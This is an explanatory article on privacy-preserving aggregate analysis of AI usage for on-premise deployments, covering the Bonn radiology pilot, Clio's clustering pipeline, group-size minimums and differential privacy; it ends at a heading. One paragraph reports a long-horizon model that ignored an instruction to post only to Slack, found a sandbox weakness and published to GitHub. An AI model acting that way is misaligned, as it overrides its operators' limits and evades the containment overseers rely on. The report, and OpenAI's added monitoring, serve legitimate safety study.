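# Privacy-preserving aggregate usage analysis for AI deployments that developers cannot inspect

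## Why some AI deployments are invisible to their developers, and what developers want to learn from them

Aggregate usage analysis describes how people use an AI system through totals and group descriptions, without showing anyone individual conversations. Companies that build large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to learn what people do with their products and where the products fail. The analysis is simplest when the conversations are stored on the developer's own computers. But many organisations run these models where the developer stores no conversations or cannot see them, so the same analysis would need those organisations' help.

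*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn installed DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download, on a single server in its own data centre. Firewall rules stop the software from reaching any public address, and the system shuts itself down if a forbidden route out opens. Twenty-two radiologists tried it in their daily work for a week in July 2025, using ten prepared prompts. For six of the ten tasks, nobody reported a critical error, defined as an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if a doctor used it uncorrected. But of the 16 radiologists who used it to draft a report's conclusion from the findings, one reported a single critical error and two reported several. The hospital now runs the platform as a service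 for more than 10,000 staff.

DeepSeek had no way of noticing any of this. It could learn of the errors only from the paper, which came out nine months after the pilot and included them only because the researchers were running a study and asked about them in a survey. A hospital that installs the same software without running a study has little reason to write up what goes wrong. Researchers in Magdeburg surveyed users of another system like Bonn's for *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026).

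### Who can see what

How much a developer sees depends mostly on how the customer obtained the model. Developers see the most from consumer accounts. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, stores what people type into its app, and a small number of its employees can read conversations for limited purposes such as enforcing its rules, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes Anthropic's system for aggregate analysis, also called Clio, in which language models summarise and group conversations and analysts see the groups. Its published findings are based on a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans and exclude all business customers. For a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic again used no data from its Team or Enterprise plans, or from customers whose own software calls its models through an API (a programming interface). For safety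 investigations, Anthropic also analyses some API traffic and restricts the results to authorised staff, according to a footnote in its announcement of *Clio* (2024).

That footnote exempts trusted organisations with zero data retention, a contract term under which a customer's prompts and responses still pass through the developer's machines but are not kept after processing. Under the exceptions in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep what the law requires, and may hold a conversation's text for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. Anthropic also keeps the verdicts of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. The developer therefore retains some information, but mostly about misuse. It would have a record of a request for help with a weapon, but normally not of a radiology conclusion that omits a tumour, since nothing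 about that conclusion looks like abuse. Anthropic's strongest models are instead subject to a 30-day retention rule, which the company began to loosen after business customers objected, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Customers can also rent a model from a cloud company that resells it, in which case the reseller may hold the conversations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, customers can forbid storage altogether for some models. Others, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are available only if the customer lets AWS keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and lets AWS staff review them. Anthropic requires this review but does not receive the conversations. Anthropic does process the data when a customer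 buys a similar product, "Claude Platform on AWS", whereas AWS processes it when the customer buys Claude through Bedrock.

On-premises copies run on the customer's own site. Some are also air-gapped, meaning that their network has no connection to outside networks, so they can't send data to the vendor. If a copy is still connected to the vendor, the contract can determine what data it sends. Google made an air-gapped version of its Gemini models generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In December 2026, AWS announced that it would offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside customers' data centres, as Business Quarter reported in *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can't see or shut down its models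 once the Pentagon deploys them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress its powerlessness, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but the claim is what one would expect for models on the classified military networks that Newsday described in its report on the filing.

Bonn's arrangement, which uses downloaded open weights, gives the developer the least information. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without contacting the developer. AWS tells its customers that a standalone copy of DeepSeek-R1 processes data locally and works independently of DeepSeek's data collection. A vendor of air-gapped software at least knows who its customers are and can write a request for statistics into the contract, whereas DeepSeek may not know that the Bonn installation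 exists.

### What developers want to learn

The loss matters because leading laboratories rely on real use to find what their tests miss. They practice what they call iterative deployment, in which a developer releases AI systems in stages and uses what it learns from each stage to correct the next version. OpenAI adopted this principle because, as *How we think about safety and alignment* explains, it sees AI as advancing through a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one about the next.

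OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example from inside the company. Some staff had access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this and other incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of approving one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and restored limited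 access.

OpenAI is judging its own product, and it has a commercial interest in the idea that releasing models helps safety. Still, both the new tests and the replay clearly needed a detailed record of what the model had done. At Bonn, that record stays behind the firewall, and the hospital's data protection officer allows it to be kept for at most 30 days.

Here, "signal" means information from real use that a developer can act on. There are five kinds, and a tool that supplies one may be useless for another.

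The simplest thing developers want to learn is how common something is. Clio showed that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of the million Claude conversations it analyzed, so Anthropic can see that improvements there would reach many people. Developers also want to know how a quantity changes over time. If critical errors in drafted conclusions doubled in the month after a hospital swapped one model for another, developers would first suspect the new model, though harder cases or less experienced staff could cause the same increase.

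New kinds of failure are harder to detect, because nobody can set up a counter for a mistake that nobody has thought of. MDedge's *AI in Medicine* describes how Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University in Atlanta, found one such error while testing a tool that summarises patients' histories. Levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, often drift up slightly for harmless reasons, but the tool recorded this drift in his prostate cancer patients as disease progression. Parikh spotted the pattern within a week because he reads all his notes. A dashboard that tracked, for example, the share of summaries with spelling mistakes or missing allergies would not have revealed it.

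To fix that fault, a developer would want a reproducible example, either an actual record or a faithful imitation of one, that makes the model write "progression" when it should not. Engineers can rerun it on the corrected model to check whether the error is gone. OpenAI's replay was an exercise of this kind, and the company could rebuild the original environments only imperfectly, even with full access to its own systems.

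Finally, a developer may need to know who is responsible for abuse. In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Although no single conversation broke its rules, the pattern across accounts was abusive. Anthropic removed the accounts, which it could do only because it could trace the pattern back to them.

### Why removing names is not enough

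Customers can't safely supply this information just by removing names from conversations and sending them to the developer, because other details can still identify people. For example, a radiologist might ask a model to draft a conclusion for a 31-year-old professional goalkeeper with a rare bone tumour, scanned in Bonn on the Monday after an away match. Any local football supporter could identify the patient from that description.

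Privacy researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary details can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are together enough to single out 87% of the US population. Language models have reduced the labour involved. In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of an AI system's interviews with 125 scientists about their work. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned a published work and had a language model with web search look for the publication. It found six, taking about four minutes and costing under 50 cents per transcript. Some were theses, which identify the speaker because they have a single author. Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on 33 of the interviews. It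 named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct.

No answer key exists for these transcripts, so both counts depend on the researchers' own checks. The interviews were also easy targets because the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals much less, but medical text is more like the interviews. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A hospital has no such agreement from its patients.

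### Totals and the minimum group size

Aggregate analysis avoids handing over conversations, but a total can still expose someone if it covers a small group. The usual defence is a minimum group size, a rule that withholds any result drawn from fewer than a set number of users or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Clio keeps a group of similar conversations only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts. Counting conversations alone would not be enough, because one user could produce every conversation in a group.

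With a minimum of ten users, the Bonn hospital could report that 16 radiologists drafted conclusions with the model, but not that three of them met critical errors. It also could not safely report that 13 met none, since anyone can subtract 13 from 16. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far any one unit's data can move a published result, protects against such subtraction more rigorously. The minimum is therefore most limiting for a rare failure in its first weeks, when a single oncologist has seen it and a developer would most like to know about it.

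Pooling counts across hospitals would help. If ten hospitals each had three affected radiologists, the total would be thirty, enough to meet the minimum count. But the hospitals would have to describe the failure in the same terms, and somebody would have to hold the small counts before adding them up, unless the addition happened inside something like a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator.

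To run such tools themselves and share only totals, customers would need more than computing power. Bonn's works council, which represents employees, approved the system on condition that the hospital collect no usage statistics for monitoring staff, so even internal counting needs someone's consent. And even if a hospital overcame every technical and legal difficulty and sent DeepSeek an accurate count of bad conclusions, DeepSeek's engineers might still not know what to fix in the next version.

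## How AI-written summaries of grouped conversations work

Anthropic designed Clio, its system for summarising and grouping conversations, now called Anthropic Insights, to reveal patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings of the 2024 version, in enough detail for other programmers to build their own versions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the same basic procedure.

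### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose a radiologist with a personal Claude subscription pastes in the scan findings for a professional goalkeeper with a rare bone tumour and asks for a conclusion. Claude's draft leaves out a second, smaller lesion in the pelvis. The radiologist points this out, and Claude adds it.

If this conversation falls into Clio's random sample, the system first answers a set of questions about it, called facets. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the conversation contains. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model of the time, answered the rest in at most two sentences each after reading the whole conversation. One standard facet was the user's overall request, which here might be "to draft the conclusion of a radiology report from a list of findings".

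The summary already omits the missing lesion, because the question was about the request. To catch such errors, an analyst would need another facet, such as "Did the user correct a factual mistake by the assistant?" A general question about requests can reveal uses that Anthropic never expected, but unexpected failures show up only if some question prompts the model to mention them.

Clio then converts each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A separate small model produces 768 numbers per answer, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. The numbers work like map coordinates, except that they locate a point in 768 dimensions instead of two. The radiologist's request would land close to "summarise the results of an MRI scan" and far from "fix a spreadsheet formula".

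Clio groups neighbouring points using k-means, a standard method in which k is the number of groups the analyst wants. The program places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the sum of ‖x − c‖² over all answers, where x is an answer's position and c is the centre of its group. The method can miss the grouping with the lowest sum, so different starting positions for the centres may produce different groups from the same conversations.

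For large samples, the number of clusters, k, can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it showing up as a separate cluster. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, however unusual it is. If only one user has encountered a new kind of failure, that conversation joins the nearest cluster, whose description will probably not mention it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, even when a single case could matter a great deal.

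Next, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a title of no more than ten words. Its input is 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and, to help distinguish the cluster from similar ones, 50 summaries from just outside it. The input does not include the conversations themselves. The radiologist's cluster might be titled "Draft and revise medical imaging reports".

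Thousands of such clusters are too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, and then renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of categories shrinks by a constant factor from each level to the one above. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 categories.

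Summaries lose much of their meaning at the higher levels of grouping. In a run on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and another asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". The bottom level grouped the first under technical guidance on language models and the second under philosophical questions about reality. The top level put both under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That label is too general for a developer to act on, so useful information has to come from the lower levels.

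Analysts browse the result as a tree or as a map with similar clusters close together. They can see how a cluster divides by language or conversation length, how those shares have changed over time, and how the answers to another facet vary across the map. If the run had included the question about corrected mistakes, an analyst might find that users corrected Claude in 12% of the conversations about imaging reports and in 4% overall. (The radiologist and these percentages are invented.) That would be a good reason to investigate radiology, but the analyst could not tell from it that Claude tends to drop second lesions. Only authorised staff can go from a cluster to the conversations in it.

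### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio first protects the goalkeeper through the prompt for the facets, which instructs the model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns. A model that follows these instructions will omit "Bonn" but might still write "a professional athlete", since that is not a proper noun.

The next step applies a minimum group size, which keeps an unusual case from forming a published cluster of its own. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company also merges clusters that are too small, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

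When Claude describes a cluster, its instructions again forbid private details. Looking for what most of the summaries have in common also helps protect privacy, since few of them will involve athletes.

Finally, a model scores every title and description from 1, for text that could identify an individual or a very small group, to 5, for text with no identifying details. The lowest acceptable score is 3, for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The scale measures whether someone could identify a person or organisation and ignores how sensitive the subject is. In one of the prompt's examples, a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because it could be about anyone. A request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop gets a 2.

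Anthropic also left geographic analysis out of Clio. For safety investigations, however, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit so that staff can trace abuse to particular accounts.

None of these layers is a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but found it hard to apply to a system that produces rich text. Removing the goalkeeper's conversation changes the size of a cluster by one, so a little random noise can hide whether the conversation was included. But nobody can predict how much removing it will change the cluster's written description. The word "goalkeeper" might appear because of a single summary among the 50 that the model read, and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word.

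Anthropic had the same difficulty with k-anonymity, an older standard that requires every published record to match at least k people. A cluster's description can include a detail that is true of only one person, even if the cluster contains a hundred users. Anthropic therefore had to rely on tests to show that the privacy layers worked.

### How Anthropic tested Clio in 2024

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each and then write 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 once the researchers supplied the list. It placed 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged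 from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects in 18 categories. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness on such subjects, which could have made both the test chats and the summaries worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

This task was easier than Clio's real one, in which no one supplies the right categories. When the researchers let Clio invent its own categories, most of the results were sensible, but it put many chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Synthetic chats written by Claude are also likely to be tidier than real ones, which move between subjects.

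Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was omitting some of the user's requests from the summary of a long conversation. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there.

These accuracy figures apply to topics. Anthropic warned in 2026 that the original paper had not validated facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and it advised against citing the published figures in support of them. The closest test in 2024 compared Claude's harmfulness ratings of the same 200 conversations with the reviewers' ratings and found good agreement (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer in the radiology example would most want to know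 whether the assistant made a factual mistake. That is a judgment about behaviour, so the 94% figure is not evidence that Clio would answer correctly.

To test privacy, the researchers applied the auditing model at several stages of a run on 5,000 Claude conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. It gave almost every cluster description a privacy rating of 5, and none a rating below 4. The researchers also tested the auditing model on 1,237 descriptions, after planting invented private details in about half of them, and it classified 98% correctly.

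The result is encouraging, but it is weaker than "no private clusters in 5,000 conversations" sounds. The same auditor serves as Clio's last filter and as the yardstick, so a kind of detail that it doesn't recognise as private would pass both. The number of descriptions was also much smaller than 5,000. With about 100 conversations per cluster, the size that the researchers assumed when estimating costs, there would have been only 50 or so. Finding no leak in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (The paper's list of runs gives 25,000 conversations for this test, which would lower the limit to about 1%.)

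The cost of this analysis is unlikely to stop anyone from running it. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the prices of the time, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Having the small model read every conversation once accounted for $45, describing the clusters for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for $0.06.

### How other companies kept staff away from messages

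OpenAI used a simpler method for its 2025 study "How People Use ChatGPT". Automated tools categorised the messages and the researchers did not read them, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it analysed 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, one of whose associates co-authored the study, describes a sample of about 1.1 million. The institute says OpenAI removed personal information before language models classified the messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* adds that the researchers worked in a "data clean room", a secure environment that accepted only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

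OpenAI's classifiers sorted messages into categories that the researchers had fixed beforehand, with 49% classed as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Fixed categories keep the same definitions from month to month, which makes changes over time easier to follow than with Clio, which creates new clusters in every run. But they can't reveal a use or a failure that nobody created a category for.

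*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), Google's first large study, analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Automatic filters first deleted contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information. The system then summarised each conversation, discarded the full text, grouped the summaries and matched the groups to official lists of occupations and household activities. This protects personal details earlier than Clio does, because Clio's first model reads the raw conversation. It would also make the study a poor way to learn about AI mistakes in radiology, because the filters could delete the findings that the model got wrong.

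A newer Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026), does provide a formal privacy guarantee for descriptions of clusters. It examined 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. Its system, Urania, applies differential privacy when it forms the clusters and uses keywords to describe them, so the guarantee does not depend on a language model omitting private details. The researchers also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and published only the totals.

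One of those totals shows that, in conversations about social media trends, people started over with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. It doesn't show whether they disliked the first image or just enjoyed seeing another version. To get a concrete example, Tucker-Ray and colleagues ran publicly posted prompts in Gemini, including one that produced a Rembrandt-style portrait of a co-author. Developers could reproduce some failures the same way without opening private conversations, but this would be harder for hospital deployments because staff rarely post their prompts online.

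Companies differ widely in the smallest group they will report on. Iscenko and colleagues dropped clusters with fewer than 10 users, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 50 conversations, which could all come from one person. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, every published figure covers more than 200 users. The 16 radiologists in Bonn who drafted conclusions would have met Google's minimum of 10 users, but not OpenAI's or Microsoft's minimum.

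Most of these studies leave out business customers. OpenAI covered only consumer plans, and Google does not log the text of requests to its paid API. *From Images to Tasks* (2026), which analysed 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations containing images, excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts. Its data came from August and September 2024, so a developer reading it would have learned about models that were two years old.

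*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) is a rare exception. Microsoft analysed 105,000 conversations that employees of its business customers had with M365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, during one week in February 2026. The conversations stayed in what Microsoft calls an "eyes-off" environment, where no person could read them, and only totals left it, after a privacy review. To compare industries, the researchers pooled conversations from 5 to 11 companies in each of banking, manufacturing and consulting. A group of hospitals would need similar pooling, and the study shows that business use can be analysed this way. But Microsoft already held all the conversations, and it left out data covered by its restrictions on moving European customers' information, which would probably exclude a hospital in Bonn.

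### Versions that run on a user's own machine

Customers who keep their conversations private would have to run the analysis themselves, and free software for this already exists. Phylliida (2025) announced OpenClio on *Show HN*, a reimplementation designed for language models that run on the user's own computer. Phylliida used it to organise about 400,000 WildChat conversations with Qwen 3 8B, an open-weights model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The output is a web page that needs no special server. The method therefore doesn't require Anthropic's models or data centres, but the announcement did not include accuracy tests like those of 2024.

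OpenClio keeps Clio's instructions to omit private details, but the page it produces lets readers open the individual conversations behind each cluster. Phylliida, who was analysing public data, said that privacy "wasn't very important to me". Showing the conversations is harmless for WildChat, but a hospital that sent such a page to a developer would be sending its patients' records.

Another version, *Kura*, summarises conversations, groups them with k-means, arranges the groups in a hierarchy and draws a map. Its maintainer, jxnl, describes the design as "privacy-first", but the example pipeline has no minimum number of users and no final audit, and its sample output includes groups of just 10 conversations. It also saves intermediate results to disk, so a customer would need to protect those files as carefully as the original chats. jxnl credits this kind of analysis with a 40% drop in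 requests to an online shop's support bot, but doesn't name the shop or explain how the drop was measured.

A hospital could add the missing protections without much programming. The minimum group size is the most awkward to add, because the software can count users only if each conversation includes some record of who wrote it, which is sensitive for a works council like Bonn's.

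## What differential privacy guarantees and what it hides

A minimum group size does not protect people when someone can compare two exact totals. Suppose a hospital publishes a running count of the radiologists who have encountered a critical error. The count rises from 14 to 15 in a week when only one radiologist was on duty. Both totals exceed a minimum group size of ten, but her colleagues now know that she encountered one.

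Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to every published total. The randomness is unavoidable because a procedure without it can meet the definition only if it ignores the data altogether, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), an update of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea.

### The definition

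Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, with the Greek letters epsilon and delta, if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

whichever of the two datasets has the extra person. In words, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The number e is about 2.72, so if ε is 1 and δ is 0, a result that had a 10% chance without the radiologist's data has at most a 27% chance with it.

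This also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who thinks the radiologist is equally likely to be in the count or not can be at most 73% sure after seeing the result, even if they know everything about everyone else. With ε at 5, the limit rises to 99%, which offers little protection.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice of ε a social question. The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023; final version by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports a consensus that values of ε up to 1 protect people well in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher values in that range don't always give meaningful protection.

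The other number, δ, is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails completely. Ted's blog post *Almost differential privacy* gives the example of a program that returns the entire database with probability δ and the number 42 otherwise, which satisfies the definition. A program that publishes the record of one person chosen at random from n people also satisfies it if δ is slightly more than 1/n. Analysts therefore set δ far below 1/n.

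### Adding noise to a count

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The analyst first works out the sensitivity of the question, which is the most that one person can change the answer. For a count of affected radiologists, the sensitivity is 1. The program then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls off exponentially on both sides:

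density at y = (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b), where b = sensitivity/ε.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 · b. For a count with ε = 1, that is about 1.4, and the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. The hospital might publish 15.8 one week and 13.9 the next, although the true count rose from 14 to 15.

This works because moving one step along the curve changes its height by a factor of at most e^ε. A published figure of 15.8 is therefore at most 2.72 times as likely if the true count is 15 as if it is 14. Dwork and her co-authors also show that nothing anyone computes from the published figure can weaken the guarantee, so the hospital can round it, chart it or ask a language model to write a paragraph about it.

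The noise doesn't grow with the number of people counted. An error of 1.4 is almost 10% of a count of 15, but about 0.01% of a count of 15,000. Differential privacy is therefore well suited to showing a developer how common something is when many people do it, but less so when few do.

### Failures that nobody listed in advance

So far the hospital has known its categories in advance. Suppose instead that its software generates a free-text description of each failure and publishes a noisy count for each description. If only one radiologist has seen the model omit a second lesion, "omits second lesion" can appear in the report only if her data is included. Adding noise to the count doesn't help, because the label alone reveals that her data was included. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss et al., 2022) shows that if δ is 0, no differentially private method can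 publish a category that wasn't listed in advance.

If δ is above zero, the usual method is to count the users in each category, add Laplace noise, and publish only the categories whose noisy count passes a threshold. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, trace this recipe to a 2009 study of search logs. The threshold is

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

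A category with one user must have at most a δ chance of appearing. It appears if the noise is at least T − 1, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for T gives the formula.

With ε at 1 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 14. The chance of publication then depends on how many users saw the failure:

| Users who saw the failure | Chance of publication |
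|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 7 in a million |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 30 | over 99.99999% |

The table assumes that each user counts towards only one category. If a user can count towards three, the simplest solution is to divide ε and δ by three, which raises the threshold to about 44.

Even a better rule would almost never publish a failure seen by only three users. Desfontaines and colleagues calculated the highest probability of publication that any differentially private method can achieve. For a failure seen by one user, it is δ, and each further user can at most multiply the probability by e^ε and add another δ. For three users this comes to δ · (1 + e + e²), or about 11 in a million instead of 7. The best rule helps more near the threshold, where it publishes a failure seen by 14 users 70% of the time instead of 44%.

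These formulas don't account for how much harm a failure does. The developer will almost certainly learn that the model's American spelling annoys 30 radiologists, but almost certainly won't learn that it omits tumours if only three radiologists notice. Raising ε to 5 would lower the threshold to 3.6, so a failure seen by five users would almost always appear in the results, but an observer could then become 99% sure that a particular person was in the data. It would be better for one of the three radiologists to report such a rare and severe failure deliberately.

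Developers can avoid the threshold for failures they foresee. If they give the hospital a list in advance that includes "omits a lesion", the hospital publishes a noisy count for that failure every time, even when nobody has seen it. If three radiologists were affected, the published count would be about 3, give or take 1.4. But a long list produces false alarms. If it had 1,000 failures and none had happened, noise would push about 25 of the counts to 3 or more. A short list of serious failures is therefore practical, but it would not have included the misread prostate-cancer marker that Ravi Parikh noticed, because nobody had thought of it.

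The noisy threshold also does not guarantee a minimum group size. A category with 13 users passes a threshold of 14.1 about 16% of the time, so a hospital that had promised never to report on fewer than 14 people would sometimes break that promise. *DPSQL+* (2026) describes a library for private database queries that avoids this problem by checking both the exact count and the noisy one.

### Who adds the noise

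In the examples so far, someone holds the exact data and adds noise once, to the total. This approach, called central noise, protects only the published results, so it requires trust in whoever holds the data. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data destroys the protection.

With local noise, each user's device randomises the answer before sending it, so nobody else can be sure of the true one. The classic method is randomised response, which social scientists devised in the 1960s for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. When ε is 1, each device sends the true yes or no with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise.

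Suppose 20,000 of a million users have seen a certain failure. About 278,000 devices will answer yes, most of them falsely. The analyst knows that about 269,000 would have answered yes even if nobody had seen the failure, so the surplus is about 9,200. Dividing this by 0.46, the difference between the chances of a true and a false answer, gives about 20,000.

The estimate is right on average, but the random answers give it a standard deviation of √(n · e^ε)/(e^ε − 1), or about 960 for a million users. With central noise, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. An error of 960 matters little when measuring something that 10% of users do, but it would hide a failure that affected 500 of them.

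Customers who run their own analysis could use an arrangement between these two, in which each customer adds central noise to its own count and sends only the result. If a developer had 40 customers with 5,000 users each, the noise in the combined total would have a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 430 if local noise were used for all 200,000 users. An error of 9 would barely change a total of 2,000 affected users. Users would have to trust only their own employer, which may well hold their conversations already.

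This works for failures on a list, but each customer has to apply the threshold separately to an unlisted failure. If ten hospitals each have three affected radiologists, the chance that any of them publishes the failure is less than one in 10,000. A pooled count of 30 would almost certainly pass the threshold, but the hospitals would need somewhere safe to combine their counts.

### Protecting a conversation, a person or an organisation

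The definition compares datasets that differ by one person, but it works equally well with datasets that differ by one conversation or one company. The analyst chooses this unit of privacy. Near and Darais consider this choice more important in many ways than the value of ε.

They illustrate it with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a shop sells in October. If the unit is one sale, the shop's published total can be very close to 632. Someone who knows what all the other customers bought can tell that this customer bought hundreds. The guarantee hides only whether the customer bought one latte more or less.

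If the unit of protection is one conversation and ε is 1, a radiologist who has 100 conversations with a model is protected only at ε = 100 across the whole record, because each conversation can multiply the probability of a given output by another factor of e. Google's Urania has this limitation because its unit is one conversation (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *URANIA*).

To protect the whole person, the analyst can limit how much each user contributes, for example by counting each user once no matter how often the failure occurred. If the analyst counts up to k occurrences per user, the noise has to be k times as large.

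Protecting every user may not fully protect the patients they write about. If three radiologists discuss the same patient, a goalkeeper, removing the goalkeeper from the data changes three users' records. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each radiologist then weakens to ε = 3 for the goalkeeper, so the probability of a result can change by a factor of up to about 20 instead of 2.72.

A company that sends statistics to an AI developer, such as a bank, may also want to hide whether the company itself had a problem. The unit of privacy would then be the whole organisation, and the noise would have to be large enough to mask everything one organisation could contribute.

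Suppose that 2,000 users in total have seen a failure across the 40 customers with 5,000 users each. One customer could add anything from 0 to 5,000 to that total, so the total's sensitivity is 5,000. With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7,000. The published figure might be 9,000 or −4,000, and it would be negative about a third of the time, so a developer could learn almost nothing from it.

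Capping each customer's count reduces the noise but distorts the total. If each customer reports at most 100 affected users, the standard deviation drops to about 140. But if the 2,000 users are spread evenly over 12 customers, each has about 167, and the cap cuts the total by 40%, to 1,200.

Counting customers instead of users works much better. Each customer answers yes or no to "Did anyone here see this failure?", so the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If 12 of the 40 saw it, the developer will usually see a number between 9 and 15. The developer can then tell that the failure isn't limited to one customer, but not whether it affected 12 people or 2,000.

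That answer is available only if the developer thought to ask the question. If the failure is unlisted, the 12 customers it reached, nearly a third of the total, fall short of the threshold of 14. The usual rule would publish the failure only 6% of the time, and the best possible rule only about 9%.

A developer with so few customers could reasonably argue for a larger δ. A δ of 1/10,000 is still far below 1/40, and it lowers the threshold to 9.5, so the rule would publish the failure 96% of the time. But the customers would have to accept a hundred times the risk of exposing a failure that only one of them had seen. No plausible setting would help with a failure that only two or three of the 40 had seen, however many of their users it affected.

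### Why frequent reports cost privacy

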